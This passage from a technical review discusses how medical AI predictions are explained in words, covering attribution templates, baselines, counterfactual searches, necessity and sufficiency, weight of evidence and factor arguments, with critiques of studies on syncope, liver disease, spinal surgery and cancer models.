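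However, the peak at two features comes from pooling the three kinds of explanation. The "because" sentences became more understandable with each added feature, up to the maximum of three. Counterfactuals scored about the same whatever their length, and the "even if" sentences scored lower as they got longer. The attribution template in the blackout system is also a "because" sentence, so these results suggest using three features rather than two. They don't show whether four would be better, or whether neurologists would agree with people judging loan applications.

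The limited feedback from clinicians favours short explanations. In *CHiRPE* (2026), a study of explanations for a system that analyses clinical language, experts asked for concise formats such as bullet points in four of 20 comments. Doctors who tried *ContextualSHAP* (2025), which adds text from a language model to SHAP charts, also preferred short, focused text to more elaborate explanations.

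### Reasons against the prediction, and the order of reasons

The attribution template for blackouts mentions only features that support the diagnosis. Speakers in the dialogues that Berman and colleagues analysed also gave reasons against a judgement. One patient wanted her heart examined because she was dizzy, and the doctor replied that diabetes could explain the dizziness and that her blood pressure was fine.

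A one-sided list of factors can mislead readers, as an example from the spinal-surgery tool shows. For an invented patient with spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal, the tool predicts a 55% chance that surgery will greatly reduce or end the pain. The average patient's chance is 61%. The factors in the patient's favour are no previous spine surgery, relatively low disability and no other illness. A reader who saw only these would expect a better result than average. The tool's second list contains the factors that lower the prediction, which are treatment at a university hospital and a relatively long duration of both leg pain and back pain.

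Babakov and colleagues also use two lists. The text starts with the features that raised the risk if the model predicts a high risk of the liver disease, and with those that lowered it if the model predicts a low risk. Each list runs from the largest SHAP value to the smallest, so the order shows the features' relative contributions without numbers.

The practitioners who tried this system found the order puzzling. One did not see why albumin, a blood protein, came first and LDL cholesterol third. The order reflects what influenced the model, but a physician is likely to read the first item as the most medically important. Babakov and colleagues point out that the model may have learned to weight features poorly because its data were limited.

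They had tried to prevent one kind of odd reason by listing a feature among those that raise the risk only if its value lies outside the normal range. If a normal albumin level raises the predicted risk, the text leaves it out. Like the replacement rule in the blackout system, this conceals part of what the model did. The rule does not cover features that lower the risk, so abnormal values can still appear among them. Another practitioner asked why an explanation of low risk listed deviations from normal instead of the normal results that made disease less likely.

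The BMI line in the QCancer text could raise the same question, because it presents a BMI above 30, which counts as obese, as lowering the risk of cancer. Omitting the line would avoid some confusion, but it would also hide a calculation that a physician might want to question.

### The baseline and absent symptoms

The baseline determines whether an absent symptom can appear as a reason. QCancer's baseline patient has no symptoms, so if the real patient has no heartburn, resetting heartburn changes nothing and its attribution is exactly zero. SHAP also gives zero with this baseline. A physician might find it reassuring that the 65-year-old has no heartburn, weight loss or anaemia, but none of these absences can appear in her explanation. Her sex can't appear either, because Rago and colleagues compare women with a female baseline and men with a male one.

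Using the average patient as the baseline can change an attribution. In the invented model from the opening section, sign A adds 0.50 to the score. If the baseline patient has no signs, a patient without sign A gets an attribution of zero for it. If the baseline is the average patient and half the population has A, the same absence gets 0.50 × (0 − 0.5), or −0.25, which makes it a reason against the disease.

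Berman and colleagues chose this second kind of baseline, the mean of past patients with the same diagnosis. They rejected the model's own starting value, at which every yes-or-no feature is 0, because the developers had coded men as 0 and women as 1, so being male could never have appeared as a factor. With the mean as the baseline, absences often appear as factors. "No other illnesses" was among the top three favourable factors for 35% of past patients, and "No previous spine surgery" for 32%. A drawback, which they acknowledge, is that an average patient is abstract, since no real patient has had, for example, 0.3 previous operations.

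This matters for exclusion arguments. Every premise in the two exclusion sentences about the Monopoly player is the absence of a finding, such as epilepsy-specific EEG activity. Attributions measured against a symptom-free patient could not have produced any of these premises.

The baseline also affects how a present finding is described. Torri describes numbers by their distance from the population mean, for example calling a systolic blood pressure of 140 "one standard deviation above the mean". Babakov and colleagues note whether a test result lies outside its normal range, which is closer to how physicians read laboratory reports. But the SHAP values that determine the order use a different baseline. A result can be normal and still far from the average of the patients in the data, most of whom had the liver disease.

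Another problem is that a feature's value may never have been recorded. In the liver data, BMI was missing for 56% of the diagnoses. For their best-performing model, Babakov and colleagues filled such gaps with estimates from the ten most similar patients. A program that names BMI as a reason should therefore check whether anyone measured it, because otherwise the sentence may present an estimate as a fact about the patient.

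### Words in place of numbers

Replacing numbers with words also requires rules. Torri's printed rules assign phrases by rank. The first feature is "the main reason", the second "also has a significant influence", and a third may follow with a plainer phrase. The second feature gets the same phrase whether its SHAP value is nearly as large as the first feature's or close to zero, so "significant" does not indicate the size of the value.

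Berman and colleagues instead use words to hint at the warrant that connects a fact with a conclusion. Doctors in the dialogues rarely stated their warrants, but their choice of words often suggested them. One doctor called a patient's blood oxygen "a bit lower than one would expect", which implies that low oxygen can indicate disease. Similarly, the spinal-surgery tool prints "No back pain" if the patient's score is zero, "Relatively mild back pain" if the score is above zero but below the average, and "Relatively severe back pain" otherwise.

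These phrases let the reader infer correctly what the model has learned. The model is a weighted sum, whose result a further function converts into a prediction that always rises with the sum. The contribution of a feature is

$$\beta\,(x-\bar{x})$$

where x is the patient's value, x̄ is the average and β is the feature's weight. Suppose the tool lists "relatively mild back pain" as a favourable factor. The word "mild" appears only when x is below x̄, so the bracket is negative. The factor counts as favourable only when the whole product is positive, so β must be negative too. The model therefore does associate less back pain with a better outcome, as a reader would assume from the phrase.

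The proof fails for models with nonlinear effects or interactions. If a model gave middle-aged patients the best outlook, "relatively young age" could be favourable for a 45-year-old and unfavourable for a 20-year-old, and neither use would reveal the pattern. The proof also fails for features with several unordered values. A reader cannot tell from "treated at university hospital" whether a public or a private clinic would have been better, or by how much.

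The phrases leave out the size of each effect, which the tool shows in a chart and in a panel of full warrants that opens on request. One warrant reads, "The less back pain, the higher the calculated probability of a successful outcome", and then gives the maximum difference as 13 percentage points. Berman and colleagues decided against adding medical causes, such as disability leading to depression and so to worse pain, because the model has learned only correlations. A causal explanation could mislead readers about how the model reached its prediction.

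### What readers made of the explanations

Rago and colleagues tested whether readers understand and trust the QCancer text more than charts. One study analysed responses from 94 members of the public, after excluding five who failed an attention check. The other had 69 medical students at British universities. Half the participants compared a SHAP chart with a chart of the Occlusion-1 values, and the other half compared the SHAP chart with the Occlusion-1 text. Everyone saw a low-risk and a high-risk patient with each of their two explanations and rated their own understanding and trust from 0 to 10.

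| Average rating | SHAP chart | Occlusion-1 chart | Occlusion-1 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| Understanding, students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |
| Trust, public | 4.82 | 5.06 | 5.41 |
| Trust, students | 6.73 (probably a misprint) | 6.03 | 5.66 |

The last SHAP figure contradicts the paper's statement that trust was lowest for SHAP in both studies, and it repeats a number from the results on understanding.

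When Rago and colleagues pooled the text and chart versions of Occlusion-1, both the public and the students rated it above SHAP for understanding and trust. Much of this advantage seemed to come from the text format. In separate comparisons, the text scored higher than the SHAP chart on perceived understanding, by an estimated 0.80 points among the public and 0.67 among the students. The Occlusion-1 chart, which showed the same numbers as the text, had no statistically clear advantage in either group.

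The evidence for text is weaker among the students than this suggests. Their estimated gain from the Occlusion-1 chart was 0.51 points, not far below the 0.67 for text, and a direct comparison of the two formats found almost no difference. Only the public reported clearly better understanding of the text than of the equivalent chart. The public also trusted the text more than the SHAP chart, but the only clear difference in trust among the students was that they trusted the Occlusion-1 chart more than the SHAP chart.

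Participants' actual understanding was poor. On a separate page, they had to pick the correct meaning of a feature's percentage from four descriptions, although the explanation they had just read included a definition. The reported odds imply that a typical member of the public had about a 32% chance of answering correctly for SHAP and 24% for Occlusion-1. For a typical student, the chances were about 24% and 39%. Guessing would give 25%, and only the students' result for Occlusion-1 was reliably better than that. Yet 72% of the public and 86% of the students named the most important feature correctly for at least three of their four patients, so many could identify the top feature without knowing what the percentages meant. Because this analysis combined the Occlusion-1 chart and text, it cannot show whether text improves actual understanding or only perceived understanding.

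The liver study gives less direct evidence for the same point. Babakov and colleagues' explanations for a random forest list features and their values. Their explanations for a decision tree also give the cut-offs the tree used, such as a long-term blood sugar reading "greater than 4% and less than 7%". Several of the cut-offs made little medical sense, but none of the practitioners remarked on them. Babakov and colleagues suspect that the practitioners read only the names of the features and whether each raised or lowered the risk.

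Eleven practitioners, seven of them gastroenterologists, gave usable answers. They rated their agreement with five statements about 24 explanations, such as that the explanation made medical sense or increased their trust in the prediction. Ratings did not differ significantly between the two models. Practitioners leaned towards agreeing that the explanations were easy to understand, but their average ratings on the other four statements did not differ significantly from "neither agree nor disagree".

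The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that explanations slightly increased the usability and trustworthiness of the predictions. Nobody rated a prediction without an explanation, so the ratings can't establish an increase. All the predictions shown were also correct, which is unrepresentative of these models. The random forest was right in 75% of cases, and always predicting the disease would have been right in 72%.

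The evidence on the spinal-surgery phrases comes from a workshop where four surgeons tried an early version. One of them was a co-author who had not helped to develop it. In his doctoral thesis, *What do you base that conclusion on?*, Berman (2026) takes the workshop as an indication that users can interpret the explanations correctly. One surgeon asked whether the effect of age was really a curve and not a straight line, and so had evidently understood what the model assumes. Another practised answering a patient who asked the reason for a prediction. This surgeon mentioned long-standing back pain, other diseases and age, and described a 76% chance of being satisfied as "10% worse" than the average patient's. That could mean ten percentage points lower, which puts the average at 86%, or a tenth lower, which puts it at about 84%.

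## When do attributions and counterfactuals give different reasons?

The QCancer text, the liver-disease lists and the spinal-surgery phrases all put attributions into words. The blackout system also prints counterfactuals. Attributions and counterfactuals for the same patient often give different reasons, though a physician who reads both might take them for two wordings of the same ones. Two models can give a patient identical attributions even though quite different changes would reverse their predictions.

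### How a program finds a counterfactual

Wachter and colleagues treat the task as a search for the altered record that is closest to the patient's own and still produces the desired output:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here x is the patient's record, x′ the altered record, f the model and y′ the target output. The squared term penalizes missing the target, d is the distance between the two records, and λ is the weight on the penalty. When λ is small, changing almost nothing minimizes the total, even though the output misses the target. The program therefore raises λ and solves the problem again until the output is close enough to y′. It also repeats the search from several random starting points, since one run can get stuck at a poor solution. Different runs may find different sets of changes, and each can be a correct counterfactual explanation.

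For the distance, Wachter and colleagues add up the absolute changes and divide each by a measure of how much that feature usually varies:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the typical gap between a person's value and the median. A counterfactual chosen to minimise the sum of absolute changes tends to leave most features untouched, whereas minimising the sum of squared changes favours many small changes. Wachter and colleagues show this with a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades. For one student, the counterfactual based on squared changes lowered the entrance exam score from 39 to 34 and the earlier grade average from 3.1 to 3.0, while the one based on absolute changes lowered only the exam score.

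The formula can't be applied directly to the blackout network, where every finding is either present or absent. The MAD of a yes-or-no feature is zero unless exactly half the patients have it, so the program would have to divide by zero. It could count changed findings instead, but then adding a brain tumour to the record would count the same as removing a pale face. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) notes more generally that the scales of different features rarely correspond. Any distance measure therefore depends on someone's judgement about which changes are equally large.

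Researchers usually assess counterfactuals on validity, sparsity and realism. Validity is the share of altered records for which the model gives the target prediction. Sparsity is how few features the search changed, and realism is whether a patient could have such a record. A valid, sparse counterfactual can still be unrealistic. The law-school data coded race as 0 or 1, and some of the first counterfactuals gave students a race of 0.3 or −0.4. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the closer result.

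A model that chooses among several diagnoses needs a separate counterfactual search for each rival diagnosis. A search that only requires syncope to lose first place may stop at the nearer rival, and the physician learns nothing about the other. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* (2022), a study of symptom-checker apps, illustrates the problem. One app explained a suggestion of temporal arteritis, an inflamed artery at the temple, by saying that it would have suggested migraine if the patient had no scalp and jaw pain. Participants understood this explanation less well than the counterfactual for a patient with migraine. The study tentatively suggests that they were still wondering about other serious causes, such as a stroke.

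### Two models with the same attributions

Suppose a patient has two signs, A and B, and the baseline patient has neither. Model OR returns 0.9 if at least one sign is present, and model AND returns 0.9 only if both are. Otherwise each returns 0.1. Both models give this patient 0.9, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so both predict the disease.

SHAP averages what a sign adds over the two orders in which A and B can be added. In model OR, A adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after B, while in model AND these values are reversed. A therefore gets 0.4 in both models, and so does B for the same reason. The attribution template would print "Because A and B are present, the patient most likely has the disease" in either case.

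| For the patient with both signs | Model OR | Model AND |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP value of each sign | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Occlusion-1 value of each sign | 0 | 0.8 |
| Smallest change that reverses the prediction | Remove both signs | Remove either sign |

Occlusion-1 separates the models because it removes one sign at a time, but it oddly gives both signs zero in model OR, which uses only those signs. LIME, the attribution method in the blackout system, can give results in between. If all four combinations of signs have equal weight, each sign gets 0.4 in both models. If instead a copy with one sign removed has half the weight of the real case, and a copy with both removed has a sixteenth, each sign gets about 0.11 in model OR and 0.69 in model AND. The template would hide even this difference, since it names the top two features without their values.

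The difference matters when a finding turns out to be wrong, as the older EEG reading did in the Monopoly case. If sign A was a mistake, model OR still predicts the disease, but model AND no longer does. An attribution template could make this clear by adding either "A or B alone would have been enough" or "the prediction depends on both". A program can choose the right wording by running the model just twice more, removing one sign each time.

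The counterfactual template does no better when it must name two features. "If A and B were absent, the disease would not be the most likely diagnosis" is true of both models. For model AND, however, removing one sign is enough, and a reader may conclude that both would have to be absent.

Exclusion arguments are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose an argument rules out a rival diagnosis because findings C and D are absent. If the model predicts the rival only when both findings are present, either absence is enough to rule it out, so the exclusion still holds if one finding was overlooked. If the model predicts the rival when either finding is present, both must be absent, and the exclusion fails if even one was overlooked.

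### Necessity and sufficiency

A feature's value is necessary for a prediction if changing that value alone changes the prediction. It is sufficient if the prediction stays the same no matter how the other features change. In model AND, each sign is necessary but not sufficient, and in model OR, each is sufficient but not necessary. Kommiya Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* that counterfactual methods look for necessary values, while LIME and SHAP mainly reflect how sufficient a value is.

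Few feature values in a real model are strictly necessary or sufficient for a prediction, so they measured how necessary and how sufficient each one was. For necessity, they let a counterfactual search change only that feature and recorded how often it succeeded in changing the prediction. For sufficiency, they held the feature fixed and let the search change all the others. The sufficiency score is how far the success rate drops compared with a search that can change every feature.

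They tested the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest on three data sets about income and loans, using 200 cases from each. In the German credit data, which have 20 features, the search found fewer than half of the requested counterfactuals, and often fewer than 30%, when it could change only one of the top three features. It found nearly all of them when it could change only the other 17, partly because it had more features to change. But even when it could change all three top features together, it did not always find more than one counterfactual. Sufficiency was close to zero in the German credit and income data because the search nearly always succeeded without changing the top feature. Higher-ranked features generally had higher necessity, however.

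Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues also studied a neural network that uses 222 features to predict whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as its first or second. For about 26% of the patients, that feature was the urgency level assigned by the triage nurse, which a template limited to LIME's top two features would have left out.

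However, the scoring may exaggerate this result because it counts distinct counterfactuals. A search that can change only one yes-or-no feature can find at most one counterfactual. If the researchers request eight, that feature cannot score above one eighth, even if changing it always reverses the prediction. Of the 222 features, 200 are complaints that a patient either has or doesn't have, while the urgency level has several values and can supply several counterfactuals.

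*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) applies the two properties to groups of features. It calls a group sufficient if the average output stays close to the original when only that group keeps its values, and necessary if the output returns to about its baseline when the program averages over other values for that group. One experiment used a model that detects bleeding in brain scans. It behaves much like model OR, since one bleed can be enough for the prediction. In the scans shown, the sufficient regions covered one or two bleeds but never all of them, while the necessary regions included at least part of every bleed. Across 20 scans, standard attribution methods often found sufficient regions but never necessary ones. An explanation based on those methods could therefore leave out a bleed that would have been enough on its own for the model to detect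 bleeding.

A group that is necessary in this sense may not provide a counterfactual. For one patient, masking all the bleeds lowered the model's output only to about 0.64, which is its output for an average image. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would still predict bleeding.

*Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (2024) gives a group a single score, the probability that it is both necessary and sufficient. It uses rules of thumb to decide which altered cases to include and how large a change in the output must be to count. Outside medicine, *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) uses necessity and sufficiency to check LIME and SHAP rankings in oil and gas exploration.

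### What a counterfactual is for in diagnosis

Much of the work on counterfactuals concerns decisions such as loans, where applicants want to know what to do differently. Leben (2023), in *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions*, distinguishes three explanations a rejected applicant could receive: that income was the most significant factor, that a higher salary would have led to approval, and that paying off a credit card is the best way to improve the score. A method that produces one does not always produce the others.

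Counterfactuals for a diagnosis rarely give the kind of actionable advice they can give a credit-card applicant. In the Monopoly case, the counterfactual for epilepsy includes epilepsy-specific activity in the EEG, which no patient could or should try to bring about. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) gives a similar example, in which a system warns a man about his risk of a heart attack but would not have done so if he were not male. The paper assigns a cost to changing each feature, so that the search prefers low-cost changes. If changing sex has an infinite cost, the search looks for changes in daily habits instead.

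The same device could help a diagnostician if the costs had a different meaning. A physician wants to know which finding would distinguish between the possible diagnoses, so the lowest costs should go to features that nobody has checked yet or that a further test could settle. If the patient has had no EEG, "with epileptic activity in the EEG, epilepsy would be the most likely diagnosis" points to a test worth considering. If the record contains a normal EEG, the same sentence points to a result worth rechecking. Wachter and colleagues also suggest using counterfactuals to find errors in a record that could have affected the decision.

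A counterfactual doesn't show how likely the test is to help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the interview the probability of syncope is 80% and that of epilepsy is 20%. An EEG shows epileptic activity in half of patients with epilepsy and in 1% of those with syncope. Finding such activity would raise the probability of epilepsy to about 93%, so the counterfactual is correct. But the chance of finding it in this patient is only about 11%, and a normal EEG would lower the probability of epilepsy only to about 11%. A Bayesian network can calculate these figures, and a template could print them with the counterfactual.

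Physicians also shouldn't infer that the model ignored the features a counterfactual leaves unchanged. In the law-school example, the counterfactuals changed race for Black students but not for white students. Wachter and colleagues warn that an unchanged feature may still have affected the decision, because each counterfactual covers only some of the model's dependencies.

### Combinations that no patient has

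A counterfactual can suggest a sensible test only if its altered record describes a patient who could exist. The search formula doesn't ensure this because it changes each feature as if independent of the others. Wachter and colleagues also applied it to a network that predicts diabetes from eight features, keeping every value within the range seen in the data. In one result, a woman's risk score would be 0.51 if her two-hour insulin level were 154.3. The counterfactual left her glucose unchanged, although the body releases insulin in response to glucose. Both values may be ordinary, but the combination could be rare or impossible. Wachter and colleagues defend the simplification for finding errors in a record, since one wrong entry need not affect the others, but it is harder to justify when the physician wants to know what a different patient would look like.

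Other methods stay closer to real data. *FACE* (2019) looks for altered records that lie in regions with many real cases and can be reached through similarly dense regions. NICE (not the guideline body) finds the most similar real case with the target prediction and copies its values into the patient's record one at a time until the prediction changes. However, Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* that a method may alter features the model doesn't use, just to keep the record believable.

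Isa, Boukari and Aliyu (2026), in *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, try to produce counterfactuals that are both short and realistic. They convert features into yes-or-no attributes and build a lattice, a network of patient groups and the attributes each group shares. The program finds the shortest path from the patient's group to one with the target prediction, which gives candidate features to change. It then tries changing features that are important to the model's predictions. Finally, it restores the original values one by one, keeping each restoration that doesn't undo the new prediction. The researchers tested the method on 60 patients whom a random forest had classified as low-risk.

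| Method | Predictions reversed | Average number of features changed |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice search | 100% | 2.37 |
| NICE | 100% | 11.87 |
| FACE (simplified to the nearest real case) | 100% | 55.68 |
| Wachter-style search | 98.3% | 61.62 |

DiCE, a method that looks for several different counterfactuals at once, reversed only a third of the predictions. The comparison favours the lattice search in two ways. The Wachter-style search measured distance by squared changes, which spreads the changes across many features, instead of the absolute changes that Wachter and colleagues recommend. Also, only the lattice search had a final stage that undoes unnecessary changes. Removing that stage raises its average to 5.05, whereas removing the lattice raises it only to 3.32. Much of the gain may therefore come from the final stage, which the other methods could also use.

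The study is weak evidence about diagnosis. All the patients have breast cancer, although the paper calls the low-risk group "benign". Isa and colleagues defined high risk by stage, lymph nodes, spread and receptor status, and the model's inputs include all of these, so a counterfactual that changes the stage may only repeat the definition. The clinical inputs also include whether the patient later died, which nobody knows at diagnosis. Other inputs are unnamed numerical components of microscope images, which a template can't describe in words. Isa and colleagues did not measure whether the counterfactuals were realistic, and the second stage of their method can produce counterfactuals outside the lattice that is meant to keep them realistic.

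*From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues, 2025) combines attributions and counterfactuals to explain a model that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The method uses SHAP values to identify influential parts of the signal, then uses those parts to select 27 real recordings as examples of five diagnostic categories. For a new patient, it takes the most similar example from the target category and aligns its heartbeats with the patient's. It then copies parts of the example into the patient's recording, aiming to reach the target prediction with as little copying as possible. It prioritises places where the two recordings differ most, so SHAP doesn't directly determine the final changes.

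With the heartbeats aligned, the program changed 78.0% of the signal on average across 963 recordings and reached the target prediction in 81.3% of cases. Without alignment, it changed 79.6% and always succeeded. Alignment therefore reduced the changes very little, although it made the results less sensitive to small shifts in time. The aligned search succeeded in 98.9% of cases when the target was a heart attack, but in only 13.2% when it was hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle), for which only 23 recordings had been suitable as examples. A template that printed a sentence after every search would therefore usually be wrong about hypertrophy.

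A valid counterfactual can also be medically wrong. Mozolewski and colleagues interviewed three ECG experts, who were concerned about a counterfactual that turned a normal recording into one showing a heart attack. It changed the chest leads in a way that did not match where heart attack damage occurs.

### Cutting a counterfactual to two features

Even the lattice search's counterfactuals don't all fit a two-feature template. They average 2.37 changes, so some patients needed at least three. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* requires counterfactuals to be irreducible, meaning that no smaller set of the same changes reverses the prediction. Shortening such a counterfactual always makes it false. If a counterfactual contains superfluous changes, the shortened version may still be true, depending on which changes remain.

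A small model from Albini and colleagues shows that the prediction may or may not reverse depending on which of a counterfactual's changes are selected. The model predicts "yes" if feature 1 is present together with either feature 2 or both features 3 and 4. Feature 5 has no effect. The case has all five features, and the counterfactual removes them all. Of the ten possible pairs of removals, six reverse the prediction: the four that include feature 1, and feature 2 with either 3 or 4.

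The counterfactual doesn't rank its changes, so a program needs another way to choose which ones to mention. Albini and colleagues calculated Shapley values with the counterfactual as the baseline and the yes-or-no prediction as the output. Features 1 to 5 receive 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 0. Keeping the top two gives a true sentence here, although removing feature 1 alone would have been enough to change the prediction. The same rule fails for a model that predicts a disease when any one of three findings is present. If the patient has all three, they receive equal values, and the model still predicts the disease after any two are removed.

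Cutting findings from a counterfactual explanation also makes the rival diagnosis look closer than it is. If five findings would have to change for the model to predict epilepsy, a physician who reads about only two may think that two errors in the record could have produced the wrong diagnosis.

The blackout network that Liedeker and colleagues describe is small enough that no cutting is needed. Its 36 present-or-absent variables allow 36 single changes and 630 pairs, so a program could run the network on all 666 altered records. If several of them make epilepsy the most likely diagnosis, the program could print the one whose findings a physician can still check. If none does, it could print that no change to one or two findings would do this. The physician would then know that the prediction does not depend on one or two possible errors in the record.

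## How can arguments show conflicting and interacting evidence?

A sentence that gives two reasons for syncope leaves out the findings against it. In a differential diagnosis, physicians weigh the evidence for and against each candidate and consider how one finding changes the meaning of another. For example, tuberculosis and lung cancer can both cause an abnormal chest X-ray. Ruling out tuberculosis gives no information about lung cancer by itself, but it makes the abnormal X-ray stronger evidence of cancer.

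The exclusion template gives reasons against the rival diagnoses but none against the predicted one, and SHAP divides a joint effect among the separate findings. Other methods present opposing reasons side by side, or keep findings together when they make sense only in combination. Some of these methods explain an existing model, while others replace it with one that reaches its conclusion by weighing arguments.

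### Weight of evidence

The weight of evidence is the logarithm of how much likelier a finding is under one hypothesis than under an alternative:

$$\mathrm{woe}(h/h':e)=\log\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid h')}$$

Here e is the finding, h the hypothesis and h′ the alternative. A positive weight supports h, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero means the finding is equally likely under both. If fever is twice as common in people with flu as in people without it, a fever has a weight of log 2, or about 0.69, in favour of flu. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) adapted this old statistical measure to explain machine-learning predictions.

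Suppose a patient has either syncope or epilepsy. The table below uses invented percentages and assumes that the findings are independent within each condition, so their weights can be added.

| Finding | Frequency in syncope | Frequency in epilepsy | Ratio | Weight for syncope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limp limbs | 80% | 20% | 4 | +1.39 |
| Confusion afterwards | 35% | 70% | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| No bitten tongue | 95% | 76% | 1.25 | +0.22 |
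| All three | | | 2.5 | +0.92 |

A template could turn this into "The limp limbs and, to a lesser degree, the unbitten tongue favour syncope, but the confusion afterwards favours epilepsy." The absence of a bitten tongue has its own weight because it is more common in syncope than in epilepsy, so no baseline patient is needed.

The weights leave out how common each condition is. That information enters separately, as the odds before any findings:

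$$\log\frac{P(h\mid e)}{P(h'\mid e)}=\log\frac{P(h)}{P(h')}+\mathrm{woe}(h/h':e)$$

If the two conditions are equally common, the odds after the three findings are 2.5 to 1 in favour of syncope, a probability of 71%. In an epilepsy clinic where epilepsy is four times as common as syncope, the same findings give a probability of 38%. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues consider it an advantage to separate the starting odds from the weights of the findings, because people, including experts, often neglect how common a condition is. But a text that included only the weights would favour syncope in both cases, so it also needs to state the starting odds.

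A comparison between one disease and all the others combined is hard to interpret when there are many possible diagnoses. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues therefore rule out diagnoses in stages. Their program might first show why the findings favour viral over bacterial diseases, then why they favour flu over other viral diseases. Each stage has its own weights, so a finding can count for flu at one stage and against it at the next.

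Weights can also reflect interactions, but only if the program calculates each finding's weight given the findings it has already considered. Palpitations would then have a different weight in a patient who feared dying than in one who turned pale and sweated. The order in which the program considers the findings can change the individual weights, but not their total. Many programs assume the findings are independent, as the table does, which avoids the extra calculation but loses the interactions.

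To explain an existing model, this method needs probabilities that a Bayesian network contains but a random forest doesn't. For a random forest, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues therefore fit a second model to the forest's predictions and take the probabilities from that. The explanation is then only as accurate as the second model. In their test, the estimated weights approached the true ones as the sample grew, but both models assumed independent findings, so the test doesn't show how well the estimates work for a model with strong interactions.

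Ten machine-learning practitioners tried the method on a random forest that sorts news articles into six categories. Seven had trouble with the starting probabilities during the tutorial, and most ended up ignoring or misusing them. They could still use the charts to answer most questions about the model. Two gave wrong answers after confusing a negative weight with a negative feature value. Physicians could make a similar mistake with a negative test result that has a positive weight.

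### Factor arguments

*Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for determining which findings belong in the same argument. A factor argument is a single path, or several paths that join, through which evidence in a Bayesian network reaches the diagnosis in question.

The main example is ASIA, a small demonstration network about lung disease. In ASIA, tuberculosis and lung cancer both have arrows to a variable that is true if the patient has either disease, and this variable has an arrow to the X-ray result. Suppose the X-ray is abnormal, tuberculosis is absent, and a physician asks about lung cancer. The factor argument first goes from the X-ray to "tuberculosis or cancer", then from there, together with the absence of tuberculosis, to lung cancer.

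Sevilla (2021), in *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks*, defined the effect of one step on a variable Y as

$$\Delta_Y=\frac{\sum_{Z\neq Y}\phi\,\Delta_1\cdots\Delta_n}{\sum_{Z\neq Y}\phi}$$

φ is the probability table that links the variables in this step, and each Δ on the right holds the evidence about one premise. Both sums run over every variable in the table except Y. The division removes any preference for one value of Y that the table would produce without evidence. The program then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

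In ASIA, the X-ray is abnormal in 98% of people with tuberculosis or lung cancer and in 5% of people with neither. Scaling these rates to sum to 1, the first step gives 0.9515 for "tuberculosis or cancer" being true and 0.0485 for it being false. In the second step, tuberculosis is absent, so "tuberculosis or cancer" is true only if the patient has lung cancer. The same two values therefore apply to lung cancer.

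The strength of an argument for one outcome is the logarithm of the ratio of that outcome's number to the average number for the other outcomes. Here it is log(0.9515/0.0485), or 2.98, which equals the weight of evidence that the X-ray provides for lung cancer in a patient known not to have tuberculosis.

To decide whether two arguments can be told separately, the program compares their combined effect with the product of their separate effects. If the two are close enough, it presents two arguments, and otherwise it joins them. The same formula shows what happens in the example:

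| Evidence used | Effect on lung cancer (present : absent) | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-ray alone | 0.9515 : 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Tuberculosis absent alone | 1 : 1 | 0 |
| Both together | 0.9515 : 0.0485 | 2.98 |

Strengths are logarithms, so the strengths of independent arguments would add up. Here the separate strengths sum to 0.64, but the joint strength is 2.98, so the program presents the two findings as one argument. An attribution list would not show this interaction, since the absence of tuberculosis matters only in combination with the X-ray.

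The full program lists the paths from the findings to the diagnosis, tests which ones must be combined, and ranks the resulting arguments by strength. Templates then turn the strongest arguments into text. In the example, the text first states the two findings, then that the abnormal X-ray is evidence that "tuberculosis or cancer" is strongly more likely to be true, and that this, with tuberculosis absent, makes lung cancer strongly more likely. Steps from cause to effect use "causes", and steps from effect to cause use "is evidence that". "Strongly" means that the log odds change by more than 1, "moderately" by more than 0.5, and "weakly" by more than 0.1.

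A contrastive version makes the interaction clearer. It begins with what one would usually infer from "tuberculosis or cancer" alone, then adds that the absence of tuberculosis makes lung cancer more certain. A one-sentence overview goes straight from the two findings to lung cancer.

However, the formula exaggerates the role of tuberculosis in this example. It gives the presence and absence of tuberculosis equal weight when nothing is known about it, but only about 1% of people in ASIA have it. Calculated exactly from the network's standard tables, the probability of lung cancer is 5.5% before any findings, about 49% after the abnormal X-ray, and about 53% once tuberculosis is also ruled out. Nearly all of the increase comes from the X-ray. The one-sentence overview's conclusion that lung cancer is present is also too strong for a probability of 53%.

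Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is a rule of thumb with no clear probabilistic meaning. They compared its results with those of a standard inference algorithm on seven networks of 5 to 37 variables, using 200 random queries for each. The average error in the probability was between 0.07 and 0.14, although the two methods ranked the results similarly, with correlations of at least 0.92. The factor arguments tended to make the evidence look stronger than it was. The calculation also becomes slow in large networks, so they recommend it for around 20 variables, while the blackout network has at least 36.

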